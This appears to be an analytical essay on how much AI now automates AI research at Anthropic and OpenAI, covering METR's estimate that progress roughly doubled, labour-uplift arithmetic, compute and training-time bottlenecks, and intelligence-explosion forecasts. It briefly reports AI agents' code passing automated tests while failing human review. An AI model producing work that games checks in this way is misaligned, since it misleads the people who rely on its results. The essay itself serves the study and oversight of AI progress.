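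Both companies borrowed from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty tasks in the work of an AI laboratory. (O\*NET is a database that economists use to study the tasks in American jobs.) The list covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Epoch AI split a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also went into more detail on decisions that need research taste, such as whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about these.

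### Anthropic's catalogue of its own work

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time.

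| Level | What AI and people do | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2: not used, marginal or assists | At most, AI speeds up parts of the task. A person drives the work and reviews everything. | Under 10% |
| 3: collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction. A person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. | 64–74% |
| 4: leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request. A person supervises, corrects and approves. | About 26% |
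| 5: autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. | 0% |

In February, Claude led less than 1% of the work.

None of these percentages is the automated share in Amdahl's law, because people still spend time on tasks that AI leads, and AI already saves them time on tasks where it only collaborates. Suppose, for illustration, that people spend 10% of the original hours on tasks that AI leads, 50% on tasks where it collaborates, and 100% on tasks at the lower levels. People would then work about 45 of every 100 hours of research. If AI came to lead everything it now collaborates on, they would work 19 hours, and more than half of those would go to the tenth of the work where AI does very little today. That tenth gets much less attention than the 26% that AI leads, but it may matter more for how long people hold research back.

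The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly AI improved. A category counts toward the 26% only once AI does most of the work in it. If many categories were just below that line in the spring, steady progress would have pushed a lot of them over it within a few months, and the remaining categories may be much further away. Forecasts that extend this trend to late 2027 depend on those categories following at a similar pace.

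Claude both gathered the evidence for the ratings and assigned the levels, so a mistake in how it understands research could affect both steps. It also worked from written records, which probably include little of what researchers settle in conversation or in their heads. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's publication, notes that outsiders could verify the figure only with a common method and a check on the Claude judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such numbers. METR has already spent about three months there, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

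Weighting tasks by staff time is reasonable for measuring how much labour AI replaces, but it gives little weight to brief decisions with large consequences. If Narayanan is right that people will keep doing the work between tasks, a list of tasks will also miss some of that work.

A catalogue of research tasks can also overstate how much people are needed, because it can include tasks that AI systems could skip. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo that summarises the main findings, which AI systems might not need to do if they can share information in other ways. They might even improve AI using methods that are nothing like today's research, which a list based on human jobs would miss.

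### From writing code to deciding what to scale up

AI has progressed furthest in writing code. GovAI reports that AI wrote a few percent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. People now spend more of their effort checking code, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human review as the company's new bottleneck.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how AI use has spread beyond coding. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. AI agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Until June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. Running time is a poor measure of results, because an agent that spends a day making no progress adds as much to the total as one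 that spends a day fixing an important bug.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list to sort the agents' text by kind of work. In January, most of it was code for experiments and infrastructure. By August, every kind of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, though they had more computing power too.

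Routine troubleshooting seems to be moving to AI quickly. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer questions in a main internal support channel, and OpenAI found no sign that they were asking people elsewhere. These declines are better evidence than the spending figures, because researchers with a broken experiment have good reason to ask a person if the AI can't fix it.

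According to GovAI, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve, though the researchers may need hours or days. The two findings are consistent if most failures in a laboratory resemble earlier ones. An AI that has seen thousands of crashed training runs can recognise what caused the next crash, but when a model trains without errors and still turns out worse than it should have, the cause may be one nobody has seen. If only unfamiliar failures are left for people, they take up little of a laboratory's time in total, but a single one can hold up an important run for days.

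People also correct AI while it works. OpenAI used AI to classify how well its agents handled real requests, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. Yet in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. This may help explain why OpenAI estimates that the task length AI handles reliably is only about 12 minutes. A task that needed this help still saves the researcher most of a day, but the researcher has to be there, so whether it counts as automated depends on the purpose.

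These corrections might not be necessary for long. GovAI points out that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. Each time a researcher redirects an agent, the company gains an example of what the agent should have done.

There is less public evidence on how well AI can analyse results. CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic reports that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. Research requires this skill, but a reproduction has a known right answer. Someone analysing a new experiment has to work out whether an improvement is real, and may have nothing to compare it with.

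High-level planning remains a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but that is weak evidence about who sets the overall direction, because a laboratory can change its whole direction with one sentence, while a modest program takes thousands of words. Better evidence comes from OpenAI's own report that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. People may choose to keep making decisions about scaling, pausing and deployment even after AI can make them well.

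OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. GovAI's tentative extrapolations give a similar date, mid-2028, for AI that can complete research projects lasting months. A research intern still needs people to define its tasks, which is much less work than doing them but may be harder to automate.

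METR's findings at Anthropic are similar. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concludes that AI speeds up research there mainly by helping researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers did describe "signs of life".

### How good AI's research taste is

Research taste takes up little staff time, so figures like Anthropic's 26% barely reflect it. But it affects the value of every experiment, and researchers have begun to test parts of it.

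Part of research is predicting which ideas will work. GovAI notes that AI already does this more accurately than human experts in some situations. A laboratory with a hundred proposals and enough computing power to test ten could benefit immediately, even if people wrote all the proposals.

Another part of research is choosing the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Much of research consists of such choices, so this is some of the most relevant evidence available. But it covers only moments when the researcher was in difficulty, when people probably choose worse than usual. An AI that does well at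 these moments could still do worse than a person over a whole project, especially if one early mistake spoils everything that follows.

In another Anthropic experiment, described by The Next Web, AI agents working on a whole problem closed 97% of a performance gap, whereas two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents had a number to improve, so they could try many approaches and keep whatever raised it. Someone had already decided that the gap was worth closing and chosen how to measure it.

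AI does less well on open-ended research, as Narayanan and colleagues found when they tested agents in an experiment called CRUX. An automated system has taken research from idea to paper, and the paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But workshops accept much weaker papers than the main conferences do, and passing review once is little evidence that the system can choose questions that matter.

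For a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though those two models lead its index of AI capability. Epoch AI studies AI progress and doesn't train frontier models, so its work differs from that of a lab that does. The result still suggests that high benchmark scores overstate how much AI can do without help on tasks that nobody has tidied up first.

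In most of the tests that AI does well on, people supplied the options, the situation or the score. AI may be able to supply these itself, but few experiments have tested this. AI also got better at choosing next steps in only five months, so it is risky to assume that research taste will require people for long. Even AI that only ranks ideas well could help a laboratory a lot. The laboratory would need people less and less for the choices that come up every hour, leaving them mainly the ones that come up every few months.

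### What AI researchers expect

Interviews can reveal parts of the job that tests miss. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers, who described their work and predicted which parts AI would take over. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and expected AI to struggle with reasoning, novelty and reliability. Two years later, their ranking of engineering and ideas looks right. Reasoning has been much less of an obstacle than they expected, but reliability still is one, judging by how often OpenAI's researchers have to step in.

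Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up people's work, then handles parts of a project while people keep control of the overall direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. One researcher at a leading company thought that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. A professor expected that by the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would do everything they could to remove people.

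Anthropic is now well into the second stage, by its own figures. The interviewees mostly agreed on the path up to that point and disagreed about what comes after. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive progress than researchers at AI companies. Company researchers know more about what the newest systems can do, but they have more reasons, financial and otherwise, to believe their work will succeed.

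Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and many of the 25 who agreed had published on related subjects or been personally recommended, so the numbers don't represent the whole field. People who take automated research seriously were probably more likely to accept. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for how many held each view.

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 about how AI was changing their jobs. Some worried that they would lose the skills they need to supervise Claude. Losing those skills could make the remaining human tasks a worse bottleneck than they are now. Researchers learn to recognise a suspicious result partly by producing many bad ones, and a newcomer who has always delegated experiments may never learn. The loss will hardly matter for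 progress if AI takes over the last tasks within two or three years, because today's experts will still be there. If it takes ten years, the people laboratories need might be scarcer and less skilled.

### Whether mathematics is a good guide

Most arguments about the remaining tasks depend on whether AI's success on well-defined problems will carry over to the rest of research. Mathematics is the main test case because AI has advanced so far in it so quickly. Patel concludes from this progress that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

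In mathematics, AI has mostly settled questions that people had already stated precisely. It does best when an answer is easy to check, such as a counterexample. Patel concedes this, and quotes a recent essay in which Toby Ord argues that AI has so far shown hardly any sign of posing important questions or opening up new areas of mathematics. But Patel argues that a great deal must be possible without these abilities, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without them.

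Ord and Patel are both right about mathematics, but they are answering different questions. Ord's argument shows that the ability to prove theorems, even hard ones, is weak evidence of the ability to choose which theorems are worth proving. It doesn't show that AI can't learn to choose, or that AI research needs this skill as much as mathematics does. Patel's argument shows that persistence and wide knowledge can produce major results on questions people have already asked. It extends to automating AI research only if most progress in AI comes from such questions.

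That claim has a fair amount of support. AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works, which they can test. Patel also observes that deep learning has needed little new theory over the past 15 years.

But a computer can check a finished proof with little computation, while the only sure way to check a new training method may be to train a large model with it. GovAI notes that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, although researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones. An AI mathematician can try thousands of bad ideas on one problem, but an AI researcher can do this only with ideas that take little computing power to test, and must choose well among the rest. So even on well-defined questions, AI research needs more taste than mathematics does.

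Ord's point may also matter more later than it does now. Published AI papers and researchers' notes contain many half-explored ideas, and AI could make fast progress by working through them without adding any deep ones. Nobody knows how far that would go. If these ideas are enough to produce an AI that learns to ask good questions, people's advantage at asking them would delay superintelligence very little. If the ideas run out first, laboratories would again depend on the few people who can identify promising new directions, and much faster engineering would mostly help those people find out sooner whether they were right.

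## How much automating tasks has sped up AI progress so far

AI could take over a lot of research work without bringing superintelligence much closer, if the tasks left to people held back everything else. One way to check whether this is happening is to measure how fast AI has been improving and work out how much of that speed comes from AI. METR made the most thorough attempt in its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

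### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself, and Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that it never asked to.

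METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
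|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| The same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | About 2× (1.3–3 would not surprise METR) |

METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. If Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggest, the later climb looks steeper than it was, which favours a lower figure. If Anthropic instead tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, the competitors' scores distort the comparison, which favours a higher figure.

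The 1.9 estimate also depends on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz reports that it was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Data from the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, with no lasting change of pace. METR's full data rule out a jump as the whole explanation. But dprkay (2026) replotted the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits quite well. If so, part of the doubling in pace came from a single increase in model size, which may not be repeated soon.

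Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's best evidence to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can debate the index, but they can't check METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speedup or for expecting no bottleneck soon. Full publication might not settle these questions, since METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

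There are smaller reasons to want a second opinion, though none points to a particular error. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free AI usage for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

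METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old level. If the causes multiply rather than add, the figure is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Either way, the estimate depends on the 80% figure, which METR calls a guess.

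The result surprised people who had studied the question closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Because the team didn't expect it, METR is less likely to have found the doubling because it was looking for one.

A more serious objection is that Anthropic may have been catching up. A comment on the blogger nostalgebraist's page *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, written after METR's report, compares the trends at different companies. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that, since they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but it roughly doubled in speed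 in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year later.

This would also help to explain the 1.4 figure, because including OpenAI's models adds the earlier speedup to the comparison period. METR partly agrees about late 2025 but thinks AI is the main reason that progress is still fast. Its reasons are redacted. The faster pace has lasted a year, but that alone doesn't show whether AI is the main reason, because OpenAI's earlier speedup lasted too.

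There is still a case for faster progress even if AI contributed little. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that if AI didn't add much labour, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than people had thought, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew much faster. This could happen if, for example, a new training method produced gains for a year. That would be good news for progress in general but would provide little evidence about whether automation can keep speeding it up.

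### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Overall progress must reach, or Anthropic must expect it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

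Anthropic said in the securities filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. That is reasonable, but whether Anthropic has met the threshold depends partly on the comparison period. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the fastest sustained pace before AI helped could have been higher than that average.

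Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

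METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had been harsher about Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the staff survey behind the report provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and such questions are hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

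### From a doubled pace to faster researchers

A doubled pace of progress implies a much larger labour uplift, which Cotra estimates in three steps.

First, algorithms must account for the whole speedup, because training compute didn't grow any faster. If algorithms normally account for two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate. If they account for half, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubts about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.

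Second, Cotra treats labour and computing power for experiments as equally important, so that

speed of software progress = √(labour uplift × growth in computing power for experiments)

where the last term counts only growth beyond the usual trend. If there is none, the labour uplift has to be the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9.

The next table applies the same two steps to different values in METR's range, to show how much the result depends on which value is correct. The lower figures apply if algorithms account for two thirds of normal progress, and the higher figures apply if they account for half. The calculation treats AI as the only cause of each speedup.

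| Pace of progress due to AI | Speed of software progress | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.45–1.6× | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.7× | 2.05–2.4× | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2× | 2.5–3× | 6.3–9 |
| 3× | 4–5× | 16–25 |

The third step allows for diminishing returns. A company that progresses faster uses up the easy improvements sooner, while its human staff keeps growing at about the old rate. The labour uplift therefore has to keep rising to maintain the new pace, and Cotra guesses that it now needs to be about 10.

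A rough calculation gives a similar number. Suppose software normally becomes three times as efficient each year, but has improved at 2.5 times that speed for six months. It is then 2.3 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. In the AI Futures Model's central case, each doubling of efficiency raises the research output needed to keep up the same pace by 24%. Keeping up the 2.5-times pace would therefore take about 3.24 times the normal output instead of 2.5 times, which requires a labour uplift of 10.5.

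### If computing power is harder to replace

Cotra's square root assumes that labour and computing power have an elasticity of substitution of one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general formula, in which σ can take other values. With equal weights, and computing power for experiments growing as usual, it becomes

speed of software progress = (½ + ½ × *u*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

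where *u* is the labour uplift. Here σ measures how well researchers' work makes up for scarce computing power, whereas the σ used for Amdahl's law concerned different research tasks. Solving for *u* gives the labour uplift that each software speedup requires:

| Speed of software progress | σ = 1 (Cotra) | σ = 0.87 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 | 4.3 | 5.4 | Impossible |
| 2.5× | 6.3 | 7.2 | 12 | Impossible |
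| 3× | 9 | 11 | 26 | Impossible |
| Limit with infinite labour | None | 103× | 5× | 2× |

The AI Futures Model uses 0.87 for coding and experiments, which hardly changes Cotra's answer. At 0.7, with the same allowance for diminishing returns as before, the required uplift rises from 10.5 to about 39, far more than even Anthropic's staff report. At 0.5, no amount of labour could have produced the doubling.

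If AI labour really did double the pace of AI progress, computing power can't have been a very tight constraint over the past year. Alternatively, something else may have helped, such as unusually fast growth in computing power for experiments. METR is confident that computing power for *training* didn't grow faster, but a company can also give experiments more computing power by shifting chips from other uses.

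Davidson similarly concludes that the doubling is evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power. It doesn't test the moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that computing power will cap the speedup at several times today's pace. For example, a σ of 0.8 would allow a doubling now but still limit software progress to 16 times its normal speed. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

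The required uplift also implies a minimum share of the work that AI must already be doing. Under Amdahl's law, a labour uplift of 10 is possible only if AI has taken over at least 90% of the work. Anthropic's figures suggest a much smaller share, since AI leads only about a quarter of the company's research. The minimum is lower if more of one research task can partly make up for less of another. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, it falls to 68%. For an uplift of 4, the minimum is 75% under Amdahl's law and 50% with an elasticity of 0.5. So either the uplift is well below 10, or researchers get much more out of their own hours when AI lets them try many more things. The second possibility would count against the view that a few human tasks will soon stop progress.

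### What staff report, and what tests have found

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models. Cotra is surprised by how closely this matches the estimate of 10. The agreement would be more convincing if such reports had a better record.

Heavy users of AI reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x in an earlier Anthropic system card, the technical document released with a new model. Some readers, including the LessWrong user wunan, suspected the numbers were inflated. Staff with access to Mythos later reported 4x, a figure Redwood Research considered very unlikely if it meant a true labour uplift.

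The pace of progress gives a rough check on self-reported labour uplift. The AI Futures forecasters put AI's effect on that pace in May 2026 at about 1.2. By Redwood Research's formula, that requires a labour uplift of 1.6, well under half of the 4 that staff reported. For November, an effect of 1.7 requires an uplift of 3.7, less than a third of the reported 12. On these figures, people have been overestimating uplift by a factor of about two and a half to three. Cotra's higher estimate would mean that they are now nearly right. The two estimates differ mainly because Cotra starts from a full doubling and adds diminishing returns, so the self-reports can't confirm either without more evidence.

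People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial by METR (2025), experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks from their own projects and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, yet believed it had made them faster. When METR had an AI agent attempt some of the same tasks, its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

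The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date. Newer data from METR (2026) suggested that AI had begun to speed developers up, probably by more than measured, because some developers avoided tasks they might have to do without it. The trial's lesson about self-reports is less dated, because people notice how much easier the work feels but may not notice the time they spend waiting for AI or correcting it.

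Counting output avoids this problem but requires assumptions about how valuable the extra output is. Using standard economic assumptions, Thomas Kwa argues in one of METR's *Notes* that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output makes it plausible that coding agents alone have raised researchers' uplift above 2. For illustration, if research output rose with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would double research output.

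Discoveries are a more direct measure of progress. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether the pace had increased. These records don't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose, but a rise in discoveries could also mean that more people were looking for them. The records also lag, because they miss most of what companies do with unreleased models. Faster discovery in mathematics wouldn't show that AI research had sped up.

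METR has also studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and classified the contributions from people and from AI agents. The contest is real AI research with a clear score and a public history. But experiments on a small model need little computing power, so the contest doesn't show how a shortage of it could hold back a leading company.

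### How far the speedup extends

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader real-world ability. That uncertainty matters here because many of the research tasks that still need people are hard to specify.

The choice of benchmarks affects the result even among well-specified tasks. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other agentic work than Epoch AI's, which depends more on mathematics at the top end. That would make Anthropic's index more relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development, but less suitable as a measure of AI's general ability. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration across several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

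AI seems able to do much longer software tasks when the results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, for big programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's standard tasks. Redwood Research had expected a factor of about 4. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, the estimated horizon is only a third to a half as long as on METR's. Together, these estimates imply that AI can handle tasks 40 to 60 times as long when checking is easy as it can in the everyday work of an AI company. Redwood Research adds that the gap between METR's tasks and everyday work doesn't seem to be growing quickly, so AI is probably getting better at everyday work too.

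Work can also pass an automated check and still be poor. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

Measurement is also getting harder. Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks in its index, so fewer benchmarks can distinguish a new model from the last one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report the same difficulty with public models. When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, a real acceleration may hardly raise the score, and the index then depends heavily on the few hard benchmarks that remain.

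If AI's judgement about open-ended research has improved only at its old pace, the index overstates how much faster superintelligence is approaching, and Cotra's figure for labour uplift is also too high. But companies can use AI's gains in coding and other checkable work to speed up the next round of that work, and Anthropic seems to have done this without waiting for AI to master other kinds of work.

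## What limits remain if AI research no longer needs people

Even if AI took over all the research at an AI company, other bottlenecks could remain. The AI systems doing the research would still need chips for their experiments, and each new model would take time to train and need data to learn from. They would also have to produce an AI that outdoes people in fields that have little in common with AI research.

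### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the risk that automated research stalls for lack of chips to run experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this risk in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the source of the general formula used earlier for labour uplift. They used 27 yearly observations of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024.

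They estimate σ from how much more computing power a company buys per employee when chips get cheaper relative to wages. A value above one would mean that researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for instance by designing experiments more carefully, so computing power sets no ceiling.

In the simpler version of Whitfill and Wu's analysis, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% fall in its relative price, which makes labour a good replacement for chips. The other version counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to get results they can trust. If chips became ten times cheaper but the largest models needed a hundred times as much computing power, a full-scale test would cost ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu estimate that the price of experiments near this scale rose faster than wages,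 yet companies kept shifting their budgets away from staff. When buyers spend a growing share of their budget on something as it gets more expensive, they probably have no good replacement for it. In this version, the estimate of σ is about zero.

| Data used | σ, raw computing power | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies, 2014–2024 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
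| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| A different measure of chip prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

(A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the right-hand column amounts to zero.)

If σ is zero, extra AI researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows with them. Better algorithms don't help, because they make experiments and the largest training runs more compute-efficient by the same proportion, and researchers then need to test at the frontier's new, higher level. Software alone could still cause an intelligence explosion if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved, but Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

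Neither estimate is secure. In the last row of the table, even the optimistic estimate is slightly below one. The pessimistic estimate is less secure still, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that it always equalled a third of training computing, a ratio a news outlet reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

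Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, whereas the one-third assumption implies 25%. A wrong ratio doesn't affect the findings if it stayed constant over the years, but nobody has shown that it did. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

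If experiments take 90% of research computing, a company that put off its next big training run could expand them by only about a tenth, whereas it could quadruple them if they took only a quarter.

Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, which is already some reason to doubt that σ is zero. AI might also learn more from small tests than people do, though Whitfill and Wu's conclusion assumes it won't. If researchers can predict full-scale results from tests a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. If AI could make the same predictions from tests a tenth of that size, it could run ten times more tests on the same chips.

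But some improvements work well only in large training runs. The research group Forethought, in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training runs stopped growing. That would halve the returns to research effort, lowering Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.6 and 0.95, which is too low for software alone to keep progress accelerating. Further acceleration would depend on how quickly companies could add chips.

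### How long training takes

A new idea helps the AI researchers only once they have trained a model that uses it. If superintelligence were five generations away and each needed a full training run of at least three months, training alone would take at least 15 months.

But companies choose how long to train. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense. On current trends, companies would reach that limit around 2027. A company that trains for too long falls behind a rival that starts later with better algorithms and chips. The estimate fits a simple formula:

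longest sensible run, in years = 1 / (growth rate of algorithms + growth rate of hardware)

Each year, algorithms become about three times as efficient, and hardware gives about 1.35 times as much computing power for the money. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.10 and 0.30. The limit on the useful length of a training run is one divided by their sum, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the limit would be about one month. A one-month run gets a third as much computing power as a three-month run on the same chips, but algorithms improving at that pace would make up the difference in about five weeks.

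GovAI mentions two other ways round the problem. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, and they can make training more efficient, so that a model needs less training to reach a given ability. Nobody knows how far either can go. Ord is sceptical of relying on the quickest improvements. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, while a new way of printing chips can take decades to develop. Ord expects AI to run out of useful changes quickly if it improves only the software around the model.

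A fixed delay before each improvement reaches the AI researchers would not by itself stop progress from accelerating. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that, with such a delay, progress still eventually outpaces any exponential if returns to research effort are above one. In the long run, the total number of times the technology has doubled is multiplied by the returns once per delay period, so with returns of 1.5 and a delay of three months, it would grow about fivefold every year. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tentatively reached a similar conclusion.

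Training time therefore seems likely to delay superintelligence by months, or perhaps a year or two if it takes many generations of models, but not by decades.

### Running out of human examples

Today's AI learned most of what it knows from people. According to GovAI, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. AI companies also pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI is better at this work than the bankers, it can learn little more from their demonstrations.

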